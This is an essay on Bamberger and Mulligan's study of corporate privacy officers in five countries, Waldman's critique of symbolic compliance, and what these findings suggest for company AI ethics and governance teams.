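# Bamberger and Mulligan's Privacy on the Ground as a model for AI safety functions

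## What did Bamberger and Mulligan find inside companies, and did it reach the products?

*Privacy on the Ground* is a 2015 book by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two professors at the University of California, Berkeley, about how large companies in the United States and Europe handle personal data. It draws on interviews with chief privacy officers (CPOs), the managers who lead a company's privacy work. Most earlier writing dealt with privacy "on the books", meaning what the legal texts say. Bamberger and Mulligan studied privacy "on the ground", meaning what companies actually do, and concluded that privacy officers play a large role in it. The book is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI developers have set up in-house ethics and safety teams that, like privacy officers, have to turn vague outside demands into product decisions.

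Bamberger and Mulligan's research started from a 1994 study of seven US companies by the management scholar H. Jeff Smith. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan 2013) recounts that Smith found the companies had no privacy policy in several important areas and failed to follow the policies they did have. Senior executives left the subject to mid-level managers with no particular expertise. One of those managers told Smith that they usually didn't know the right answer and would "just try something". Smith blamed the ambiguity of US law. Federal privacy statutes covered particular kinds of data, such as credit reports, and companies with no clear duty waited until somebody outside forced them to act. Smith proposed making the law clearer through one set of principles for everyone, industry codes built on those principles, and a government data protection board.

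Congress passed no general privacy law and set up no dedicated regulator. Yet by 2012 many large companies had a chief privacy officer, law firms had built privacy practices, and accounting firms were selling privacy audits. The privacy officers' professional body, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), had more than 12,000 members. Smith's explanation doesn't fit this well, because the law was still ambiguous but much of the neglect had gone, at least at the companies that were hiring these people. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change to other pressures, including state laws that make companies disclose data breaches and a more active Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

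### Who they asked

To learn what had changed inside companies, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom academics, practicing lawyers, regulators, advocacy groups, trade groups, consultants and journalists had named as leaders in the field. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer brought a list of topics but let the conversation depart from it. They began in 2008, took place mostly in person, and lasted from 90 to 135 minutes. The researchers also read organization charts and process documents, and talked to managers and engineers who carried out privacy policy at the same firms.

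*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) reported Bamberger and Mulligan's first results, from the United States, and presented them as the first study of corporate privacy management in fifteen years. They interviewed the privacy officers of nine US companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*, a legal commentary on the research. By 2013 they had done more than sixty interviews, including those in Europe. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they did more than 100 interviews across five countries for *Privacy on the Ground*.

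Bamberger and Mulligan studied nine companies that experts admire because they wanted to see the practices other firms look to when working out what good practice is. The nine are not a cross-section of American business, and Bamberger and Mulligan never claimed they were. The sample can show what a well-regarded privacy office looks like and how its head explains the job, but not how common such offices are. It also can't show that these offices protect anybody, because there is no comparison group of companies without them and the main sources are describing their own work.

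The officers gave strikingly uniform answers even though they came from regulated and unregulated industries and from legal, technical and operational backgrounds, which lends the finding some support. But people admired by the same experts often know each other, and they may have picked up a shared way of talking. The finding also flatters the people who supplied it. In a talk quoted in IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, Mulligan told privacy professionals that earlier debates had overlooked them ("They missed you"). Intel and Nokia provided some of the research money, as did a consumer-privacy fund and a research center with National Science Foundation support.

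Privacy programs were less advanced outside the admired group. In the year the book came out, IAPP (2015) worked with the accounting firm EY to survey nearly 800 people and concluded that privacy governance in organizations was "still nascent". Just under a quarter of respondents had created their organization's privacy program themselves.

### What the leading companies did

The US officers described the law as a minimum. Much privacy law relies on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they agree to it. The officers found this of little help with new products. For example, a service might run on many connected devices and constantly pass data between them. A transfer alone can reveal a customer's location or need for a particular medical treatment. The customer could feel betrayed even if the company had given full notice and obeyed every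 statute.

The companies wrote what Bamberger and Mulligan call "company law", internal rules that apply throughout the firm in every country where it operates. These rules cover the company's own policy choices as well as its legal duties. The standard was what customers expect. Every officer mentioned customer expectations in some form, and several described privacy as a matter of trust. The officers managed privacy as the risk that the company would break customers' expectations while pursuing its business goals.

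This idea of privacy is broader than notice and consent, and it pushes a company to think about problems that no statute covers yet. Its weakness is that the company is mostly managing risk to itself. A use of data that harms people without their ever noticing, or that people have grown resigned to, does not look very risky to the company.

Solove asked Bamberger and Mulligan what managers could learn from their research, and they named three practices of leading firms. One is that the privacy officer has access to the board of directors and top management, who give the privacy function attention and resources.

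Another is that the head of the privacy office is a boundary-spanning officer, a senior person who deals with regulators, advocates and peers at other companies and translates their demands into company policy. Bamberger and Mulligan report that the US officers spent about half their time with outsiders. The officers said they needed to because views about acceptable uses of data kept changing. Their superiors often had no fixed idea of what the office should do. One officer's bosses asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to tell them what that meant.

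The remaining practice is distributed expertise, which means placing trained staff inside business and engineering units to raise privacy issues while products are still being designed. One company had 20 people who worked only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their business units. Another had 30 to 40 full-time staff and 400 part-timers. In some companies the privacy lead in each unit reported to the CPO, while in others embedded staff reported to their own unit's executives. Junior staff mostly spotted issues and passed them up, while senior staff wrote policy for their unit. Some companies also gave product teams tools to use on their own, such as a privacy questionnaire that adapts as the team fills it in. Others added privacy warnings to the system that already tracked a product's cost and performance.

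The executives who ran a business unit were responsible for how it handled data. The privacy office helped them and could call for an audit if it heard something bad. A senior chief privacy officer (CPO) and the privacy staff in the units depend on each other. A CPO with no staff in the units is likely to hear about a product shortly before launch, when changes are expensive. Junior privacy specialists need a senior CPO to turn to when a product manager refuses to change the plan.

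The book opens with Yahoo, which in 2004 gave the Chinese government information that identified the dissident journalist Shi Tao. He went to prison, and Yahoo faced lawsuits and a humiliating hearing in Congress. Several years later, the company fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customer data. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that the law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had strengthened its privacy staff and started a human rights program.

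The case is suggestive, though the scandal might have made the executives more determined even without new staff. It also concerns a decision made at the top of the company. A CPO works every day with the lawyers and executives who decide whether to fight a government demand, but less closely with the engineers who decide much of what a product does with data.

### What the engineers remembered

Ari Waldman, a law professor then at New York Law School, admired the earlier research and wanted to know whether the officers' idea of privacy had made it into design work. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms and nearly 80 technologists. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman 2018) draws on interviews with 40 of these lawyers and technologists, and the technologists in this group came from high-tech companies.

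The privacy officers' idea of privacy as customer trust mostly hadn't reached the products. Many of the technologists had no clear idea of what privacy meant. Those who did usually meant telling users what happens to their data or keeping hackers out. Nine explicitly equated privacy with encryption. Most of the lawyers also thought in terms of notice and choice. When trust in the company came up, it was often about revenue. A former Google engineer recalled the company reasoning that customers who feel safe will keep sharing data, so Google can keep selling them ads. This is the officers' idea of customer trust with the commercial motive made explicit.

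These people remembered little distributed expertise. Several engineers had never met a privacy specialist at work. Eleven recalled hearing about privacy only when they joined, in one case during a five-minute talk. Many knew of no checklist or assessment they could have used. They worked in teams of engineers, under engineers who reported to other engineers, and settled privacy questions by intuition. The lawyers did not make up for this. Several in-house lawyers waited for designers to come to them, which only works if the designers can recognize a privacy problem. One outside lawyer wrote privacy policies with the FTC in mind because nobody else read them.

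Google formally had a version of the structure that Bamberger and Mulligan describe, with a dedicated privacy team whose representatives were supposed to take part in design. But former employees told Waldman that the team concentrated on security, stayed apart from engineering work and cleared products at the end of the process. One remembered a manager announcing that privacy had "checked the boxes", so the project could go ahead. Three had the impression that the privacy staff did not really want to get in the way.

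Waldman also points to finished products. Snapchat promoted messages that vanish after a few seconds, but recipients could save them in several ways, and until October 2013 the app stored videos in an unprotected part of the phone. The first release of Pokémon Go took full access to the Google accounts of players who used them to sign in, which its developers later called an error. Uber's app left code on phones that let the company recognize a device after the owner had deleted the app. Uber used this code to catch drivers setting up fake accounts, but the code could also identify ordinary users.

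These results may not contradict the earlier findings. Waldman himself says only that the officers' vision is "not yet fully realized". The two projects covered different people, several years apart, and some of the engineers worked at start-ups that few experts would have named as privacy leaders. Waldman does not tie Snapchat, Pokémon Go or Uber to the firms in the earlier sample. An engineer may also follow a privacy requirement without knowing that a product manager had agreed it with the privacy office. Even at a leading firm with tens of thousands of employees, 320 people with privacy duties would leave many engineers who never meet one.

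Still, the engineers' accounts should lower confidence in what the officers said about their own influence. Bamberger and Mulligan did interview engineers, but these were responsible for carrying out privacy policy and so were the least likely to report that there wasn't any. The officers knew what they had set up, but they were poorly placed to know how often programmers under deadline used it. A study that followed particular requirements from the CPO's desk to the finished product would give better evidence of the officers' influence than either set of interviews.

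### Symbolic compliance

In 2018 Waldman complained that good intentions at the top had not spread. A later, harsher charge is symbolic compliance, in which companies create offices, policies and paperwork that look like obedience to a law but change little in the product. The idea owes most to the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how US employers responded to civil rights law. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and opened grievance offices. Over time judges came to accept these as signs of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination, so employers helped define what the law required of them.

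Waldman applied this argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and took it further inside technology companies in *Industry Unbound* (2021). In the book, Waldman argues that these companies promote a narrow idea of privacy, turn it into a compliance exercise and limit what privacy staff can do about design. As a result, employees who sincerely see themselves as privacy advocates end up helping the company keep collecting data.

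The right remedy depends on which of Waldman's two diagnoses is correct. If the officers' ideas have failed to spread, companies need more embedded staff, better training and mixed design teams. If the privacy office mainly gives a company something to show regulators, hiring more people for it could make matters worse, because the company would look better while its products stayed the same.

Bamberger and Mulligan were worried about empty paperwork too, but they saw a different cause. In 2013 they quoted a review of European data protection law by Neil Robinson and colleagues at the research organization RAND, who warned that a focus on mandated procedures could produce "paper regulatory compliance". Bamberger and Mulligan later told Solove that they had found more such box-checking in France and Spain than among leading firms in the United States and Germany. In their account, a senior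 officer with room for judgment is a remedy for symbolic compliance, whereas in Waldman's later account the officer can contribute to it.

Waldman's own interviews contain some of the best evidence that privacy work inside a technology company need not be a show. Many of the designers who spoke of a commitment to building privacy into products mentioned regulators' effect on their employer. Designers at companies that had gone through a powerful regulatory order could describe specific things they did about privacy, while those at companies where the order had meant a simple fine or one or two new hires were much less able to. One engineer at a company under a consent decree, a settlement that binds a company to change its conduct, said that nobody wanted to be responsible for it happening again.

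But the same interviews suggest that the structure is not enough. Google and Facebook were both under FTC orders, and Waldman does not count either as a success. An order to set up a "comprehensive privacy program" seemed to do less than one that carried heavy penalties and required specific changes, at a company whose executives were committed to complying. This comparison rests on several interviews at companies that Waldman leaves unnamed to protect the speakers. It also concerns what designers could describe, not whether their products collected less data or used it more carefully.

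Figures on spending and seniority don't show whether privacy work reached the products either. The *Governance Report 2014* (2014) gives an average privacy budget of $2.4 million for the companies interviewed from the Fortune 1000, the thousand largest US companies by revenue. That is enough to fund a real department, though a small one for companies of that size. But a company could spend the money on audits and notices without changing any products.

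The senior post now looks less secure than it did when the book appeared. Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Leaders Confront Identity Crisis as AI Takes Hold* (2025) reported that the traditional CPO role was disappearing at some large companies, including Google, and becoming a hybrid job with AI duties at others. New top-level posts devoted only to privacy were becoming rarer, and pay had stagnated. Bamberger and Mulligan had foreseen part of this, telling Solove that privacy officers were already taking on fairness, data ethics and the social effects of machine learning. These wider duties may bring an officer into more decisions, or may just leave less time for each. The model depends heavily on one senior position, which the company can abolish.

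## What gave privacy officers their power?

A company can abolish its chief privacy officer's job, so the officer's influence depends on the company seeing a need for one. Bamberger and Mulligan think US companies saw the need because they were unsure what the law required and had reason to fear getting it wrong. Since senior managers couldn't look up the answer, they needed somebody who knew what regulators, advocates and customers would object to, and that person gained influence. The argument is based on research on organizations, which finds that people gain power inside a company when they handle something external that the company depends on, such as its good standing with regulators.

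### How the uncertainty became costly

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It turned its consumer-protection powers to personal data in 1995, when it began holding workshops on the internet economy. Companies, advocates and academics argued there about acceptable uses of data, while reporters and congressional staff followed the discussions. FTC staff also swept websites to check their privacy practices, published research and guidance, and negotiated codes of conduct with industry.

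Enforcement gave companies a reason to follow these discussions. The FTC pursued practices it considered unfair even when companies had told customers something about them, so a careful privacy notice no longer guaranteed protection from enforcement. Small advocacy groups could bring federal resources to bear on large companies by asking the agency to investigate them.

State breach-notification laws also made data breaches public. Before these laws, a company could lose customers' records without anyone outside hearing about it. By the time of the research, 45 states required companies to tell the people affected, and breaches became news stories. Investigations and settlements often followed, and other companies could read the settlements to see what practices the company had to adopt. Advocates used the stories to keep up the pressure, and boards of directors started paying attention.

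The privacy officers' professional association, IAPP, helped them work out what to do. One officer said that privacy was so poorly understood outside the profession that a request for $500,000 to research customer consent would fail. It helped to cite what Microsoft or Procter & Gamble already did. Companies shared their methods freely because, an officer explained, protecting personal information was worth more to the industry as a whole than to any single company.

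This account is plausible, but the US interviews can't show how much each pressure mattered, because the pressures all grew over roughly the same years. The officers were also explaining their own importance, and they benefit from a vague standard that only experts can interpret. The European interviews provide a better test, since European regulators put pressure on companies in different ways.

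### Detailed rules in France and Spain

France, Spain and Germany all had national laws based on the same 1995 European directive on data protection. In France, the national regulator, the CNIL, mostly determined what privacy meant. Companies had to notify it of their databases and get its authorization for some uses. Privacy officers described instructions so detailed that they covered the sentences in a consent form or listed each permitted item of data, such as last name, first name and gender. Officers took difficult cases to the CNIL and, as one put it, "it's the CNIL that decides."

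An officer who mainly passes on the regulator's answers has little authority of their own. Experts had picked out the French officers as leaders, but few had more than one or two people working full-time on privacy. More than half did the job part-time themselves, some for only 15 or 20 percent of their hours. One remembered starting the job "alone in the desert", with no clients and no boss.

Spain had a more aggressive regulator that could impose large fines. This got companies to hire privacy staff, but it didn't make the staff influential. Several officers thought full compliance was impossible. One kept a "thermometer" that matched the company's processes to articles of the law. It stood at 82 percent, and the company accepted the rest as risk. Another officer said that businesses with millions of customers treated fines as a kind of tax. Consumer groups and unions brought privacy complaints,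 but the officers mostly saw these as a way to gain leverage in other disputes. So Spanish companies faced penalties, publicity and pressure groups, and still gave privacy officers smaller staffs and weaker links to the board than American or German companies did. Some high-tech companies were trying to bring privacy into their business units, as their peers abroad had, but even they had far less staff and internal support than the leading American and German companies.

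Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that privacy leads in Britain came from lower levels of management and that privacy was less integrated into companies' decisions than in Germany or the United States. But the legal scholar Francesca Bignami, whose work they cite, groups Britain with Germany as a country that relied on self-regulation. If she is right, leaving companies room to interpret the law does not reliably produce a powerful privacy officer.

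### Why Germany matters

The leading German companies ran privacy in much the same way as the American ones, even though German law is stricter and more comprehensive than US law and German officers put more weight on legal compliance. Their data protection officers (DPOs), the European counterparts of CPOs, all dealt regularly with the board. Between five and 17 people reported directly to each DPO, and another 56 to 300 handled privacy elsewhere in the company. Several DPOs spent 40 percent or more of their time with outsiders. One had added privacy approval to the company's existing process for funding new software, so a project got no money until the privacy office approved it.

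Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the similarity to the role of German regulators, who mostly advised companies and could not issue binding rules. Companies therefore had to work out for themselves how the law applied to a new product. One DPO had a policy of bringing the authority only solutions, never questions, whereas some French officers went to the CNIL for answers.

German DPOs also had legal protection. The law required any company with more than nine employees processing personal data by computer to appoint one. The DPO reported directly to top management, and the company had to provide resources and training and could not punish the DPO for doing the job. Some DPOs said this independence made it easier to tell the business no.

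German privacy officers had an ally in works councils, which represent employees inside companies and have a legal right to help decide how the employer uses staff data. They can block a system that monitors workers. French works councils have much weaker rights, and management can go ahead after informing them. Some of the pressure that advocates put on American companies from outside therefore came from inside German ones. The councils' role also made privacy a question of fairness to employees, and memories of how the Nazis had used personal records added moral weight. When one company debated whether to extend European protections to its operations elsewhere, its chief executive asked how it could justify treating an employee or customer in Africa with less respect.

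The legally required post of data protection officer (DPO) had existed for years before it carried much power. Many companies had met the requirement grudgingly by appointing an outside lawyer, and one DPO estimated that more than half of companies had no DPO. The likely fine was too small to worry them. The DPOs said that their authority and budgets grew after scandals and new breach-notification rules made privacy failures public. They also needed staff to be effective. One recalled writing 15 guidelines and policies in a day, which had "absolutely no effect" because there was nobody to help put them into practice.

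Germany is weaker evidence because its companies did not arrive at these arrangements independently. German DPOs told Bamberger and Mulligan that they had used their resources and legal independence to model the role on their American counterparts, whom they knew through professional networks. Some of the similarity is therefore probably due to imitation. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because French and Spanish officers knew about the American model through similar networks and struggled to get the resources to copy it.

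### Does ambiguity help?

Bamberger and Mulligan conclude that corporate privacy practice changed "because, rather than in spite, of regulatory ambiguity". This needs qualification. US privacy law was also ambiguous in the early 1990s, when Smith blamed that ambiguity for companies' neglect of privacy. A company that is unsure of its duties can do nothing if nobody is likely to find out or object.

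The comparison suggests several conditions that have to accompany a vague standard:

- A regulator has to apply it to new practices, so that waiting for clearer rules is risky.
- Failures have to become public. In Germany the DPO's legal position was already in place, and publicity seems to have made companies take it seriously.
- Somebody whom managers regard as having a legitimate complaint has to keep pushing. Spanish companies saw many complaints as opportunistic and changed little in response.
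- The company has to let its own experts interpret the standard, and the experts need some way to learn what works elsewhere.

French companies were starting to change when Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed them. The CNIL had publicly condemned a tutoring company, Acadomia, in 2010, and a 2011 law let it publicize its inspections and sanctions. The CNIL's surprise inspections and audits rose by 50 percent in 2012. One privacy officer raised the risk to the company's reputation with the chief executive, who agreed to pay for automatic audits and for pop-up warnings where staff typed comments into records. This suggests publicity can strengthen a privacy officer even where the rules are detailed. But the CNIL was also cutting paperwork and relying more on checking companies afterwards, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of publicity.

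A vague standard also gives the company as a whole discretion, and executives decide how much of it the privacy officer gets. Waldman's later research suggests they may not give much. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, he did 125 interviews over four years and described a "coercive bureaucracy" that technology companies use to limit privacy reforms and weaken their own privacy professionals. Those companies operated under much the same ambiguous US law that Bamberger and Mulligan credit with making privacy officers powerful.

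Five countries are too few to establish what gave privacy officers their power. They differ in their labor relations, legal cultures and industries as well as their privacy rules, and a different combination of these could explain the same pattern. Bamberger and Mulligan call their European lessons tentative and say their Spanish sample is too small to generalize from. Smith's counterexample is enough to support the finding that ambiguity is not sufficient, so I trust that finding more than any particular list of what else a country needs.

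### What changed at Yahoo

Bamberger and Mulligan use Yahoo as their example of a company that changed while the law stayed the same. Yahoo exposed Shi Tao to the Chinese authorities and later fought the National Security Agency in a secret US court. Shi Tao had used a Yahoo account to tell a New York web editor about an official document, according to Toronto Review of Books' *If Netizens United* (2012). The document restricted what Chinese media could report about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. At a hearing in Congress, Yahoo's leaders were called moral "pygmies".

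Bamberger and Mulligan credit Yahoo's stronger privacy staff and the human rights program it had set up in between. In an interview with Solove, they say the company could now recognize a government demand as a human rights question, when it might once have seen it only as routine legal compliance.

But the scandal may be enough to explain the court fight. *Shi Tao, Yahoo!*, a paper on the case, argues that an internet company can't earn a reputation for trustworthiness only by obeying local law everywhere, and Yahoo's executives had just learned this from a public scandal.

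The two demands also came from different governments. An American company can challenge the US government in an American court, even a secret one, and expect to stay in business, but Yahoo had no comparably safe way to defy state security in China. So Yahoo's legal options would have differed between the two cases even if US law had not changed.

The staff and the human rights program can explain Yahoo's decision only if they were in place before it, and the interview gives no dates for either. It would also help to know who first proposed going to court and whether anyone senior objected. Without these details, the example is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it.

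### Requiring companies to appoint an officer

In *The Modern Privacy Function*, Mulligan and Bamberger doubted that legally requiring companies to have a privacy officer would work on its own. They had also studied privacy officers in US federal agencies, who described a conflict between independence and access. One official said that "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent". An officer needs independence to oppose a plan, but project teams may not invite an outsider to the early meetings where they make the important choices.

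Data protection officers at some German companies had to weigh independence against closeness to the business. A few thought their legal independence obliged them to keep privacy experts in a central unit, where they could judge projects from a distance. Others placed staff throughout the business and accepted closer ties to it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, extended the requirement to appoint a DPO across Europe. The requirement covers public bodies and organizations whose main activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Employers may not tell DPOs how to carry out their legal duties or dismiss them for doing so. The GDPR also introduced a general requirement to give notice of data breaches, ended the general duty to register data processing with regulators, and allowed fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide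 revenue for the most serious violations. In law, this gave French and Spanish officers several of the advantages that their German colleagues had.

Bamberger and Mulligan did their interviews before the GDPR took effect, so the interviews can't show whether DPOs appointed under it became independent in practice or gained influence over products. Their German interviews do show how a company can meet a requirement to appoint a DPO without giving anyone much power. Some companies preferred an external DPO because canceling a contract is easier than removing a protected employee. A privacy lead in another country said their company had outsourced its German DPO. They found out only after trying to reach the previous DPO, and didn't know the new one's name. The GDPR still lets organizations hire a DPO under a service contract.

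## What happened when companies built AI ethics teams in a similar way?

Many companies gave AI ethics to their privacy office because the office was already there. Fairness was already becoming part of a privacy officer's job when Solove interviewed Bamberger and Mulligan in 2015. For *Management Structures and Functions* (2024), Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues interviewed people between 2017 and 2019 at companies with a significant commitment to data ethics, which covers harms such as bias and manipulation as well as loss of privacy. Most of these companies had assigned the work to a chief privacy officer or another privacy manager. One manager said their team had become "the de facto ethics team" because colleagues kept bringing it questions that weren't about privacy. Hirsch and colleagues think companies chose privacy managers "more by default than by design".

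They also ran a survey in 2019. Almost 90 percent of respondents said their company had a chief privacy officer, but only 17 percent said it had a data ethics officer. A third said that a committee formally reviewed ethical concerns, and more than 40 percent said their company had only an informal process or none. Companies that took data ethics seriously were probably over-represented among respondents, so the typical company was likely doing less.

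Some privacy officers welcomed the wider job. One recalled her chief executive telling her to take "compliance" out of her title, because the job was about customer trust. Until then, business units had mainly wanted to get their products past her. When she started asking whether customers would trust a product, they saw the point, and she thinks this made the products much better. The question worked because the business units already wanted to keep their customers. It would help less with harm to people who aren't customers, such as job applicants whom a client's software rejects.

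The idea of copying the privacy office also spread to government. Jules Polonetsky was chief privacy officer at DoubleClick and AOL in the early 2000s and later founded the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. He told Axios in 2024 that privacy officers' experience could guide the chief AI officers whom US government agencies were appointing. He warned that the posts could be "for show" if agencies didn't give the officers enough staff and authority.

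### Who runs AI governance now

No single department has taken over AI governance, meaning the rules, reviews and staff an organization uses to control its own use of AI. In the spring of 2024, IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Privacy departments had primary responsibility for AI governance at 22 percent of organizations, legal and compliance departments at another 22 percent, and IT at 17 percent. Very few organizations had a separate AI governance department, though 39 percent had a committee that dealt with it.

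Privacy staff often get some of the AI governance work even when another department is in charge. In the same survey, 57 percent of respondents said the privacy function would become more involved in AI governance. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that over 80 percent of privacy professionals already had duties beyond privacy.

IAPP's members are largely privacy professionals, so its surveys may overstate their role. In a spring 2026 interview for AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged "a little bias" and said there was still no consistent model. Some organizations add AI to a privacy officer's existing work. In others, the officer moves to AI almost full-time and somebody else takes over privacy.

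IAPP suggests that privacy departments are better suited to lead AI governance than IT departments. Where privacy was in charge, 67 percent of respondents were confident that their organization could comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, compared with 52 percent overall and 36 percent where IT was in charge. This is weak evidence because the figures measure confidence rather than compliance. Privacy staff may also have been rating their own work, and companies that take regulation seriously may be more likely to choose privacy to lead.

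### Adding AI to the privacy review

IBM's Chief Privacy Office became responsible for AI as well as privacy, according to the same IAPP report. The office already had a system for tracking privacy impact assessments, which examine how a project could affect the people whose data it uses, and it expanded this system to cover AI. IBM eventually changed the office's name to the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The company also placed compliance specialists in its business units to help assess new AI systems, and created an AI Ethics Board to decide on policy.

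In piggybacking, AI ethics staff attach their questions to a review that product teams already have to complete. If they add a question to the privacy form about whether a model works equally well for men and women, the product team will probably answer it, because the project can't move forward until the form is complete. A separate ethics review would need its own staff, a place in the schedule and some way of making teams take part. Piggybacking gives the ethics staff all of this without a fight over new powers.

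But the AI review also takes on the limits of the privacy review. Chief privacy officers generally deal with data that identify a person, as Hirsch and colleagues point out, while data ethics covers any data about people that could be used to harm them. If only projects with personal data need a review, a harmful AI system that uses none may never get one. A product team that treats the privacy form as a box to check, as former Google employees described to Waldman, will probably treat the new questions the same way. In its account, IBM explains how the process runs but doesn't name a product that changed because of it.

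### What AI ethics staff told researchers

In interviews, AI ethics staff described much less orderly arrangements. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) drew on Bamberger and Mulligan's work and asked which company structures help or hinder responsible AI, meaning efforts to find and fix unfairness and similar harms in AI products. They interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in late 2019. One described running into the question "Whose job is this?" Fourteen of the 26 were working on their projects alone, and 11 were volunteering time outside their official jobs.

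Most of the organizations acted only when bad press or legal risk pushed them to. Staff sometimes used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models the company was about to release. This work carried some career risk for volunteers, and many had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews.

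*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found similar problems in interviews with 25 AI ethics practitioners, including employees, academics and consultants. Product teams worked toward launches and numerical targets, and ethical concerns were hard to quantify. Ethics staff had little support from senior leaders, so they had to rely on persuading engineers and product managers. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships this persuasion depended on.

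Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 AI ethics and governance professionals about their dealings with product teams. These professionals had no authority over the product, but they made progress when they could present a change as a response to regulation or a way to improve product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the simplest version a company can usefully release.

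The legal and quality arguments for ethics work succeed because they fit the way product teams already make decisions. Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said their employers judged them on work that brings in revenue, and product teams tracked things like clicks and how many customers leave. A legal requirement comes with a penalty and often a deadline, so a manager can justify spending time on it. A quality problem can go on the list with the other bugs. For example, if a face-analysis system makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women, engineers can measure the error rate and try to reduce it.

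Fixing bugs can't settle whether the company should sell face analysis to the police at all, and a product team has little reason to argue for giving up its own product. Unless a law forbids the sale, the ethics staff have neither of their two useful arguments.

Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups asked that people at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors, have the power to stop an AI system. They wanted companies to treat this veto as final. Most of Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers had much less power, though one German office could hold up a project's funding.

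All three studies are a few years old, and much more research has appeared since. In September 2025 Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Wesley Hanwen Deng of Carnegie Mellon University presented a review of more than 70 recent studies at IAPP's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2025). The session's program also listed what AI governance could learn from privacy practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The review was motivated by the difficulty of forming a coherent picture from findings scattered across so many studies.

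The law has also changed. Ali and colleagues described an environment that was still "fairly unregulated", whereas companies now have to deal with the AI Act. Ethics staff can therefore argue from regulation more often than they could in 2019, but only about harms that the law covers.

### How these teams compare with leading privacy offices

The leading privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied had access to the board and top management. In IAPP's survey, only 10 percent of respondents named a lack of board support as a challenge for AI governance, but 35 percent said it lacked representation at senior levels and 64 percent said its budget was too small. Where the privacy department was in charge of AI governance, about two-thirds of the budgets for it were below $100,000. Boards therefore seem to support AI governance but give it little money.

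Seniority also mattered in Rakova's interviews, but it was that of whoever happened to raise a concern. Several people said that colleagues listened to them because of their rank. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had seen ethical problems but couldn't get managers and the team to communicate. The data scientist said that more senior people made the decisions. In a leading privacy office, the data scientist could have gone to the chief privacy officer.

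There is less evidence about the outside role. Executives valued a US privacy officer's outside contacts because the FTC was bringing cases. AI ethics staff also felt outside pressure, but much of it came through the press, and a damaging news story can get executives' attention without giving them a standard to meet. Companies had plenty of published AI principles to choose from, but Rakova and colleagues, who cite one count of 84 sets, say it remained very unclear how to put them into practice.

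An ethics officer in this position can't show what regulators will accept by pointing to a series of settlements, as a privacy officer could. As regulators apply the AI Act to particular products, the role may become more like the privacy officer's. The IAPP now certifies AI governance professionals, which could help them build a network like the one privacy officers used to share their methods.

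Some companies have copied the practice of placing trained staff in business units. At TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, executives appoint "data stewards" throughout the business. The stewards get special training and help colleagues submit AI impact assessments. Mastercard relies more on a central team, which screens AI projects across the company and brings in other experts when it needs them. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council that the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer jointly lead.

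Few organizations seem to staff AI governance on the scale of the leading privacy offices. Respondents to IAPP's survey expected to need about ten people for it on average over the following year, which is too few to attend many product meetings. Some of the companies Bamberger and Mulligan studied had hundreds working on privacy, though the comparison is a bit unfair because IAPP surveyed organizations of all sizes.

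Companies can also cut these teams easily. Microsoft had an ethics and society team that helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of its members elsewhere in a reorganization, leaving about seven. An executive told them that more of the work would happen inside product teams. Microsoft laid off the remaining members a few months later, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years.

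Moving ethics work into product teams follows Bamberger and Mulligan's recommendation on paper, but it only works if the people who move still have time for ethics and can get help from somebody senior when their new manager disagrees. Microsoft's remaining office could have given them that help, but outsiders can't tell from a headcount whether it did.

Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, went on to lead Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. Twitter cut the team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. The heads of AI ethics teams had nothing like the job protection that European law gives data protection officers.

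### Does a privacy office have the right skills?

Even a well-funded privacy office may not know enough about AI to run AI governance. In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, Troester-Falk argues that privacy professionals already know how to do much of the work, including assessing risks, checking vendors and documenting decisions. But they have to learn how AI complicates familiar problems. When a customer asks a company to delete their personal data, for example, a privacy team knows how to find it in the company's databases and at its vendors. If a vendor has already trained a model on the data, removing its influence may require retraining the model or specialized techniques that many vendors don't have.

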